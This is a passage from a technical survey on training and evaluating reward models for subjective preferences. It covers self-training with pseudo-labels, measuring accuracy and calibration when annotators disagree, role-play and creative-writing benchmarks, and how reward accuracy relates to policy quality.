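| Seed, 4,800 labels | 63.4% (4,800) | 59.2% (4,800) | 61.3% |
| 1 | 64.4% (6,375) | 61.4% (6,918) | 62.9% |
| 2 | 63.6% (7,084) | 62.6% (7,652) | 63.1% |
| 3 | 63.4% (7,738) | 61.0% (8,149) | 62.2% |
| 4 | 63.8% (8,030) | 58.8% (8,328) | 61.3% |

With 2,250 human labels, four rounds of self-training raised the average from 58.8% to 62.1%, slightly above the 61.3% achieved with 4,800 human labels and no self-training. With 4,800 labels, self-training raised the average to 63.1% in the second round, but it then fell back to 61.3%.

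All of that fall came from attractiveness, the more subjective of the two qualities. Fang and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted noisy data. A high share of pseudo-labels doesn't explain the fall, because added pairs made up about 42% of the final attractiveness data in the run that declined but 54% in the run that improved. Some of the fall could also be chance. With about 500 test pairs per quality, the averages are uncertain by about 3 points, although using the same pairs every round makes the rounds easier to compare. The last round added only 179 attractiveness pairs, about 2% of the data, yet accuracy dropped by 2.2 points.

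The paper's headline results for new characters match the best round for each quality in the table. If the team chose the rounds using these test pairs, the published gains are too high. Adding self-training to the margin improved the policies' average scores on CharacterEval and RoleplayEval by at most 0.05 on a five-point scale. The abstract of the 2026 paper by Fang and colleagues presents the margin but doesn't mention self-training.

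### How self-training goes wrong

Self-training adds pairs that fit what the model has already learned, with no human labels to correct its errors. If a seed model slightly overvalues dramatic gestures, it will be most confident about pairs in which the more dramatic reply also has other strengths. Training on those pairs strengthens the preference for gestures, so in the next round the model can confidently label pairs that differ mainly in their gestures.

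Deliberately worsened replies do little to help a reward model compare replies of similar quality. A model can learn to reject a reply in which Doraemon claims to be someone else without learning which of two faithful replies people find more appealing. If many of the rejected replies had their gestures removed, the model can also rank those pairs correctly by rewarding any reply that contains gestures, and a policy trained on its scores may then add gestures everywhere.

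Developers can look for these problems after each round, using comparisons with several human votes that they never use for training:

- Accuracy rises on pairs where people agree but falls on pairs where their preferences diverge.
- Predicted probabilities on split votes move towards 0 or 1 while the votes stay the same.
- Chosen responses in the pseudo-labelled data are longer, more predictable or fuller of gestures than those people chose.
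- People who label a random sample of the accepted pairs agree with the pseudo-labels less often than the model's confidence implies.

Keeping the model from the best round requires a separate validation set, since choosing by test accuracy inflates the result.

### More comparisons from human rankings

*RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) got more comparisons out of each human judgement by having annotators rank five replies to the same role-play prompt, then converting each ranking into pairs. The paper calls this approach "continuous implicit preferences", but the labels contain only an order, and training uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. It compares three ways to form the pairs.

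| Pairs used | Pairs from five replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the ranking | 4 | Training failed to converge reliably |
| Best or worst against the others | 7 | Early gains, then unstable accuracy |
| Every pair | 10 | Steady gains for two passes, then a slight decline |

Ding and colleagues blame the failure of neighbouring pairs on weak, purely local training signals, but noise probably contributed too. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if five replies are spaced 0.5 points apart, 38% of judgements between neighbours should favour the worse reply. The best and worst replies are 2 points apart, so only 12% of judgements between them should favour the worst.

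Better human labels made training more stable. The team filtered uncertain samples by majority vote and a second check, then asked several experts to re-examine only the best and worst replies in the uncertain groups. Both steps improved accuracy. The final model, which also used other role-play and general preference data, reached 88.3% on the team's own role-play benchmark, compared with 70.6% for the best existing open model.

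The comparison favours the new model because its training data and the benchmark drew on the same role-play collections and similar criteria. The team also discarded cases where the experts couldn't decide, which removes examples of divided opinion, as HelpSteer2's filtering did.

### Labels that are consistent with one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without human labels altogether. Their method searches for a set of labels that a pretrained language model finds easy to predict from one another. It maximises

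$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I,$$

where $y_i$ is the label on example $x_i$, $I$ counts contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. For comparisons, a contradiction means labelling A better than B and also B better than A. Without this term, the search almost always gave every comparison the same label.

The search starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that is most likely under the model and fixes any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises $U$ and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on. Keeping some changes that lower $U$ helps the search escape a poor set of early labels.

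On Alpaca, a dataset of comparisons of assistant responses, a model trained on these labels agreed with the majority vote of four people 68.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for a model trained on human labels and 65.2% for one trained on labels from GPT-4o. The human training labels came from one person per pair, so testing against a majority vote favours a method that finds the common view and ignores individual taste.

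The team also labelled 5,000 pairs this way to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model graded this assistant and one trained with human labels. Their average scores matched, but the first assistant scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.

In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, and built comparisons in which the preferred poem always contained the word "sun". The method did no better than guessing, because the model's general standard for good poems gives no indication of this preference.

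### Whose preference a pseudo-label represents

The poem experiment suggests that, without human labels, pseudo-labels reflect whatever idea of quality is most prominent in the pretrained model. With a seed model, they reflect the preferences of the people who labelled the first comparisons, but exaggerate the majority's view.

Suppose 80 of 100 human labels on similar pairs favour warm advice over blunt advice. A well-calibrated seed model predicts 80%, which just meets a threshold of 0.8. If it then labels another 100 such pairs, it marks the warm response as preferred in every one. The combined data favour warmth by 180 to 20, so the fitted preference rises from 80% to 90% and the score gap from 1.39 to 2.20, even though people's preferences haven't changed. If opinion were split 60 to 40, the pairs wouldn't meet the threshold.

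Huang and colleagues prove that self-training improves a reward model, assuming that the seed model and its confident labels are right more than half the time. Where people disagree about advice, "right" can only mean agreeing with the majority, so the proof doesn't guarantee any improvement for people who disagree with the majority.

Xu and colleagues address this by giving each user separate pseudo-labels. The same unlabelled response can count as good for one user and bad for another, and the method leaves it out for users whose preference is unclear. Judging single responses requires scores that are comparable across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same if all of a prompt's scores shift by the same amount. The method therefore adds a small penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero.

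In four tests, adding pseudo-labels without this penalty lowered accuracy for users in the training data by 2.9 to 6.5 points. With the penalty, pseudo-labels raised their accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. For new users, who supplied 10 or 50 labels each, the gain was at most 0.6 points.

The gain also depends on which models wrote the unlabelled responses. In a test with simulated users and 20% of the labels flipped, the gain was 3.21 points when the same language models had written the labelled and unlabelled responses, but only 0.66 points when other models had written all the unlabelled ones. Developers who improve their policy and then label its new responses with an old reward model face a similar mismatch between labelled and unlabelled responses.

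## Evaluating a reward model when there is no single right answer

Most of the gains described so far are in accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher. When people disagree, even a perfect model falls short of 100%, and accuracy doesn't measure whether the gaps between scores match how divided people are. Other tests do, but some need several labels per pair, so the choice of test depends first on the labels available.

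### One held-out label per pair

Suppose 60% of the test pairs split people 90 to 10, and the other 40% split them 55 to 45. A model can't do better than pick the majority's choice every time. If each pair has one label from a random annotator, its expected accuracy is

$$0.6 \times 0.90 + 0.4 \times 0.55 = 0.76.$$

No model given only the text can be expected to score above 76% on these labels, though one also given information about the annotator might. This limit also depends on how developers prepare the labels.

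| Test labels for the same pairs | Highest expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random annotator | 76% |
| Majority vote of three annotators | 81% |
| Only pairs on which three annotators all agree | 93% |

The same model, judged by the same population, could therefore score 76% on one test and 93% on another.

Developers seldom know the true splits, but they can roughly estimate the ceiling from two labels per pair. If two random annotators agree at a rate $a$, the ceiling for single labels lies between $a$ and $\big(1+\sqrt{2a-1}\big)/2$. In the example they agree 69% of the time, which gives a range of 69% to 81%. *Diffusion Reward Models* puts agreement on HH-RLHF at about 63%, so the ceiling there should be between 63% and 75%. A reward model can agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another just by predicting the majority choice, so exceeding human agreement is not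 evidence that its judgment is better than theirs.

Log loss is the average of $-\log$ of the probability that the model gave to the actual label. It can distinguish between models with the same accuracy, such as the three below, which always pick the majority's choice.

| Predicted probability for the majority's choice | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 55%, matching the true split | 76% | 0.47 |
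| 76% on every pair | 76% | 0.55 |
| 99% on every pair | 76% | 1.11 |

The overconfident model does worse than a coin flip, which has a log loss of 0.69.

Calibration tests measure this kind of overconfidence directly. Among pairs where the model gives the higher-scoring response about a 75% chance of being preferred, annotators should choose that response about 75% of the time. One label per pair is enough because the test pools many pairs, and 100 pairs are enough to estimate the rate to within about 8 points. Dividing every score by a constant often corrects overconfidence without changing accuracy, but developers should fit the constant on separate data. *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of an open judge model called CLM, reserves 30% of its items for such adjustments and tests on the rest.

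The model that predicts 76% everywhere would pass this calibration test, since it is right 76% of the time. Another check is whether accuracy rises after dropping the pairs with the least certain predictions. If a model predicted the true splits, dropping the near-even pairs would raise its accuracy from 76% to 90%. The constant model's predictions are all equally certain, so they give no basis for choosing which pairs to drop. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that accuracy on one set of helpfulness pairs rose from 80.8% to 88.1% after dropping the 30% with the most uncertain predictions.

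### Several labels per pair

A model can still make large errors on individual pairs when it is well calibrated on single labels. Suppose it predicts a 75% preference for the first response in every pair of a group. If annotators unanimously prefer the first response in half of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, the model will look perfectly calibrated on that group. With several votes per pair, developers can detect the errors by comparing each prediction with that pair's vote share.

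The votes are noisy too. With four annotators, a pair whose true split is 75 to 25 gets a three-to-one vote only 42% of the time. Developers can correct for this noise on average by subtracting $s(1-s)/(n-1)$ from the squared difference between the prediction and the vote share $s$, where $n$ is the number of votes. In the example above, the corrected average is 0.0625, which corresponds to a typical error of 25 percentage points.

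A useful baseline for models that predict a distribution of ratings is to predict the dataset's overall distribution for every response. *Diffusion Reward Models* compares the model's predictions and this baseline with repeated human ratings on a five-point scale, using the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the distance was 0.80 points for the model and 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the model also did better on this measure, 0.85 against 1.02, but slightly worse than the baseline on two other measures of distance. A model that can't beat this baseline may capture how much people disagree in general without predicting which responses they disagree about.

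Developers can also test whether small score gaps identify diverging pairs. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues ran this test on two large published reward models and on the small ones they trained. On MultiPref, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had an AUROC of 0.494 and a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model had one of 0.400, where guessing gives 0.5. The Nemotron model tended to give wider gaps to pairs on which annotators disagreed than to other pairs. The Skywork model gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% when annotators agreed and 76% when most of them had called a tie.

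Measuring accuracy separately by strength of preference shows which pairs a gain comes from. In the ceiling example, an overall gain of 2 points could come from a gain of 3.3 points on the clear pairs or 5 points on the near-even ones. A gain on the near-even pairs matters less, because about half of readers would prefer each response. The ceiling also differs between the groups, so an accuracy of 55% is the best possible result on the near-even pairs but a very poor one on the clear pairs.

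### Measuring preference strength

None of these tests measures whether score gaps reflect how much better one response is. The Pearson distance correlation, which Kaufmann and colleagues introduced with ResponseRank, does this by comparing the sizes of the gaps and ignoring their direction. With $u$ for true utility and $r$ for the model's score, it is the ordinary correlation, across random pairs of responses,

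$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\big(|u_i - u_j|,\; |r_i - r_j|\big).$$

Suppose stories A, B and C have true utilities of 0, 1 and 4. The true distances are 1 between A and B, 4 between A and C, and 3 between B and C.

| Scores for A, B and C | Pairs in the right order | Pearson distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 18 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 3 | 0.76 |
| 0, 3, 4 | 3 of 3 | 0.14 |
| 0, −1, −4 | 0 of 3 | 1.00 |

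The first three models have perfect accuracy, but the third puts the large gap between the wrong stories. The last model gets every preference backwards yet has a perfect correlation, so the correlation is only useful alongside accuracy. The correlation also ignores the overall scale of the scores, so it can compare models with different units but can't detect overconfidence. For reward models, both responses in a pair should answer the same prompt, because the level of the scores can differ arbitrarily between prompts.

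The main limit is that nobody knows the true utilities in real data. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley-Terry model on all of a large dataset and using its scores as the ground truth for evaluating models trained on small subsets. This measures how much of the full model's information a method recovers from less data. But the full model's score gaps partly reflect how many people agree, as in the example of the typo that 99% of readers notice. A high correlation with those gaps is therefore not evidence that a method has learned how much people care. Correlating a method's score gaps with held-out strength grades would be a more direct test, though it would be limited by how people use the grades.

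### Tests without new labels

Five further tests need only the model and some text. Each can reveal a fault, but passing them is weak evidence that the model's scores match people's preferences.

| Test | What a failure shows | Why a pass proves little |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the responses | The judge responds to position | A model that scores each response alone always passes |
| Paraphrase a response | The score depends on wording that readers may not notice | A model can be steady and wrong |
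| Count cycles among three responses | No single ranking fits the judge's choices | A model with one score per response always passes |
| Compare scores with length and format | The score may be tracking surface features | It may be tracking some other feature that nobody checked |
| Compare models trained independently | At least one of them is wrong where they differ | They may share the same mistakes |

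Even for a judge that reads both responses together, a cycle is not always a fault, since majority preferences can be cyclic.

Paraphrasing works better for advice than for stories, because readers judge stories largely by their wording. For stories, developers can make changes that readers shouldn't care about, such as replacing curly quotation marks with straight ones, and compare the change in score with the typical gap between two different stories. If the score changes by nearly as much as that gap, many of the model's rankings are due to noise.

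People sometimes want more detail, so a correlation between score and response length isn't always a fault. A cleaner test is to pad a response with repetition, which shouldn't raise its score. Where labels exist, developers can also compare the model's accuracy on pairs where the chosen response is longer with its accuracy on pairs where it is shorter.

Disagreement between independent models limits their average accuracy. If two models pick different winners in 40% of pairs, exactly one of them must be wrong about the label for each of those pairs, so their accuracies can't average more than 80%. High agreement, however, doesn't guarantee a minimum accuracy. Two models that both prefer cheerful stories to sad ones could pass all five tests and still be wrong for every reader who likes sad ones.

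On any test that has labels, it is useful to compare the model's score with those of simple rules. *CLM-as-a-Judge* reports results for always choosing the first option, choosing at random and choosing by length. On HaluEval, a test of spotting made-up facts, CLM scored 58.1%, the same as always choosing the first option, so the score alone is not evidence of skill.

### Benchmarks with a right answer

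RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench, two common benchmarks for reward models, mostly avoid matters of taste. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, chose correctness over preference labels because they considered preferences a subjective target. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The labels come from a different source in each domain:

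- For factuality, two language models judged each response, and the team kept only those on which both agreed.
- For precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", a program checked compliance.
- For maths, the team used majority voting among answers and then checked every example by hand.
- For safety, GPT-4o applied rubrics and people verified the results. The team was cautious where users might disagree about what a model should do.
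- For focus, the team generated the rejected responses from altered prompts so that they would miss the point.

The sixth domain, Ties, comes closest to testing questions without a single right answer. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has several correct answers, and the model should score them all above the wrong ones. It also earns credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. Scores of 5 for red, 4.5 for green and 2 for brown would pass. But the test treats people as indifferent between red and green, which is different from some people preferring red and others green.

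*FastGuide* (2026) describes JudgeBench as a set of response pairs, each written by the same model, with one correct response and one containing a subtle error. The questions cover general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. The labels are based on correctness, so there are no contested preferences to remove.

In *Skill-RM*'s (2026) comparison with earlier systems, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which outputs a single score, has the highest RewardBench 2 result, at 84.1. RationaleRM, a generative model, has the highest JudgeBench result, at 82.0. Small differences between papers mean little because their test sets vary. For instance, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out Ties and reserves another 500 cases for developing its method. *CLM-as-a-Judge* tests on 70% of the items and reports 87.6 for an 8-billion-parameter Skywork V2 model.

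### Benchmarks of role-play and creative writing

For RoleRMBench, the role-play benchmark by Ding and colleagues, three annotators with at least a master's degree in natural language processing compared each pair of replies, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The team kept a pair only if the chosen reply was better on at least one quality and no worse on any other. This rule removes the pairs on which tastes are most likely to diverge, such as a livelier reply paired with one truer to the character.

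A high score on RewardBench 2 doesn't carry over to RoleRMBench, where Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scores 64.2. The best existing open model on RoleRMBench, internlm2-20b-reward, scores 70.6, but *Diffusion Reward Models* reports only 56.3 for it on RewardBench 2. GPT-5 scores 67.6 on RoleRMBench, below GPT-4o's 69.1. The RoleRMBench percentages are consistent with only 50 to 71 pairs in each of the seven categories, or 431 in all, so each average is uncertain by about 4 points and each category score by about 12.

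*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) takes its labels from upvotes on a Reddit forum where people write stories for a shared prompt. Its test set has 2,480 pairs. Both stories in a pair needed at least 10 upvotes, and their upvotes had to differ by at least 25%. The story with more upvotes, the winner, also had to be the later post, so that it hadn't had more time to collect votes. The winner was longer in 65% of the resulting pairs, and the team removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side.

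These filters improved accuracy. A small Bradley-Terry model reached only about 65% when the team ignored posting times in its training data, and about 70% when the team didn't balance length. The model trained without length balancing also strongly preferred longer stories.

The 25% rule removes pairs with similar upvote counts, but a remaining difference, such as 14 upvotes against 10, could easily be chance. Readers also upvote each story separately instead of choosing between two, and a story that divides its readers can still collect many upvotes. The labels therefore don't show how many people would have preferred the other story.

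A Bradley-Terry model trained on LitBench's 43,827 training pairs scored 78% on the benchmark, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A later paper, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reports lower LitBench scores. EnGRICH trains judges on human critiques and a mixture of preference data that includes some of LitBench's, and its best judge scored 69.6%. The highest score in the comparison, 69.8%, went to UltraRM-13B, an older model that scored only 53.1 on RewardBench 2. UniRRM-14B had the best RewardBench 2 score in the same table, 72.7, but scored only 63.1% on LitBench.

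WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness* (2025), has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres. The team first removed responses with factual errors, serious grammatical problems or clear departures from the prompt. Trained annotators then scored each remaining response from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair if at least two of three annotators favoured the same response and the scores differed by at least 1. This removes ties and narrow differences, but can leave some pairs on which annotators disagreed. If the score difference is an average over annotators, a pair with differences of 2, 2 and −1 would pass with an average of 1, even though one annotator preferred the other response. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 of the pairs, which have therefore been through the same filter.

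The paper's main claim is that standard reward models average 52.7%, barely above guessing, while generative reward models that reason before they choose achieve 81.8%. The 81.8% is one model's result in English. The three generative models average 65% across both languages, or 58% without the best one. One of the four standard models was designed for maths, and two have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Another standard model reached 62.6% in English, well above chance for 1,200 pairs.

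The paper also emphasises swings between genres, from 18.2% to 81.8%. Both extremes occur in Chinese poetry, where the percentages are consistent with 2 and 9 correct answers on a test of 11 pairs.

The two writing benchmarks found different effects of reasoning. In LitBench, training a generative model to reason before choosing lowered its accuracy from about 78% to 72%. In *Beyond Correctness*, untrained judges that reason at length did no better than the others.

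| Benchmark | Source of labels | Contested pairs | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Correctness checks by programs, models and people | Avoided by design | 84.1 in *Skill-RM*'s comparison |
| JudgeBench | Correct answers | None | 82.0 in *Skill-RM*'s comparison |
| RoleRMBench | Majority of three annotators | Removed if each reply is better in some way | 88.3 for its authors' model, 70.6 for the best other open model |
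| LitBench | Reddit upvotes | Removed if vote counts are close | 78% after training on its data, 69.8% in the 2026 comparison |
| WritingPreferenceBench | Scores from three annotators | Ties and small gaps removed, some split votes kept | 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese |

None of these benchmarks tests whether a model knows when people are divided. That requires individual votes, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

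### From accurate rewards to better policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict the quality of the responses that a reward model helps to produce. They used each of 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests, mostly of maths, coding, knowledge and following instructions. The models' RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

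The link was much weaker in reinforcement learning. The team trained policies with 17 reward models, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks. Reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, with averages close to the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a good reward model rather than download the model itself.

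The evidence is weaker for personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores have rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with reinforcement learning results, higher than those of the two other benchmarks it tested. These values are consistent with a comparison of only six reward models, which would be too few to establish any link.

Accuracy can mislead because it weights all test pairs equally, while training a policy against the reward model favors the responses with the highest scores. Suppose 1% of responses contain a flaw that makes the reward model wrongly score them above all others, and it ranks every other pair correctly. It is wrong only when exactly one response in a pair has the flaw, so its accuracy on random pairs is 98%. But if developers use it to pick the best of 500 responses, it picks a flawed one 99% of the time.

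In *Diffusion Reward Models*, a less accurate reward model gave a better policy. ArmoRM beats FsfairX on RewardBench 2, 66.5 to 62.9, but the policy trained with ArmoRM scored 71.5 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 for FsfairX. The average over all the paper's benchmarks would have predicted this order, since it is higher for FsfairX. The most accurate version of preference-over-preference training also didn't have the best win rate. ChARM's more accurate rewards hardly improved its smaller policy on one of two role-play benchmarks.

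### What group normalisation keeps

The training algorithm also determines which properties of the scores matter. GRPO turns each score $r_i$ into an advantage relative to its group, which sets how strongly training raises or lowers that response's probability:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

GRPO discards the level and scale of the rewards in a group but keeps their relative spacing, so adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number has no effect. The table shows four responses in the same order each time.

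| Scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0, 1, 2, 9 | −0.85, −0.57, −0.28, 1.70 |
| 0, 2.8, 2.9, 3 | −1.73, 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 |

The second-best response has a positive advantage in every row except the third, where its advantage is negative and training makes it less likely. A correct order is therefore enough for picking the best response, but not for GRPO. A margin affects GRPO only if it changes the relative sizes of the score gaps, not if it scales them all by the same factor.

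Some versions of GRPO skip the division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues, who use GRPO to train the EnGRICH judge, only subtract the average, which preserves the scale of the scores. The policy then learns slowly if the reward model gives all its responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them accurately. Malik and colleagues cite work from 2025 that found this kind of effect, in which the variance of the scores on a policy's own responses mattered as well as accuracy.

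Kaufmann and colleagues saw a possible effect of spacing in a simulated driving task, where they used a different reinforcement learning algorithm. ResponseRank and a Bradley-Terry model had nearly the same accuracy (84.3% and 84.5%), but the policy trained with ResponseRank earned a final reward of 12.1, compared with 11.6 for the policy trained with the Bradley-Terry model. In a simulated walking task, ResponseRank was slightly more accurate but its policy ended with a lower reward, though the results varied so much between runs that the difference could be due to chance.

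### Who judges the policy

Language models usually judge the final comparison between policies, which can make the evaluation circular. If the judge learned from the same comparisons as the reward model, it reproduces the same annotators' tastes and mistakes. Suppose training raises a policy's true quality by 0.2 points, and a shared bias, say towards dramatic gestures, adds another 0.8 to the judge's score. The judge rates the new policy 1 point higher and prefers it 73% of the time, while people prefer it only 55% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues' main win rates have this weakness, since their judge and training data both drew on UltraFeedback. A judge with separate training data helps, but it can still share a base model with the reward model, or a bias towards long answers.

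Judges can also consistently favour one kind of response where people are divided. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge always chose the response that complied. In six others, one model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge chose against it five times. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. Tests of a reward model meant to capture taste need these prompts, so developers should keep them and compare the judge's choices with several human votes.

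Blind human comparisons avoid the circularity, but it takes about 400 of them to measure a win rate to within 5 percentage points. The result also depends on which responses are compared. Fein and colleagues had 46 people compare model-written stories that their reward model had ranked, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair, and report that people's preferences consistently matched the ranking. However, each pair consisted of the highest- and lowest-ranked of 64 stories, which is a much easier test than choosing between two good ones.

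### A minimum report

A reader can judge a claimed gain if the developers report the following:

1. Who labelled the test pairs, how many labels each pair has, and what share of pairs the filters removed.
2. Accuracy and log loss, with an estimate of the ceiling, separately for pairs on which people agree, prefer one response slightly or diverge.
3. Predicted probabilities compared with vote shares, after any rescaling on separate data.
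4. The same results for a plain Bradley-Terry model with the same base model, data and tuning effort, and for simple rules such as choosing the longer response.
5. The number of test pairs on which the new and old models differ, how many of those each gets right, and how much the results vary between training runs.
6. The quality of policies trained with both rewards from the same starting model, including the algorithm, its normalisation and how the developers chose the final checkpoint.
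7. Blind human comparisons of those policies, with ties and split votes. If a language model is the judge, the report should name its base model and any training data it shares with the reward model.

The fifth item is easy to provide and often decisive. Suppose two models differ on 100 of 1,000 pairs and the new one is correct on 60 of those 100. Its accuracy is then 2 percentage points higher, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time.
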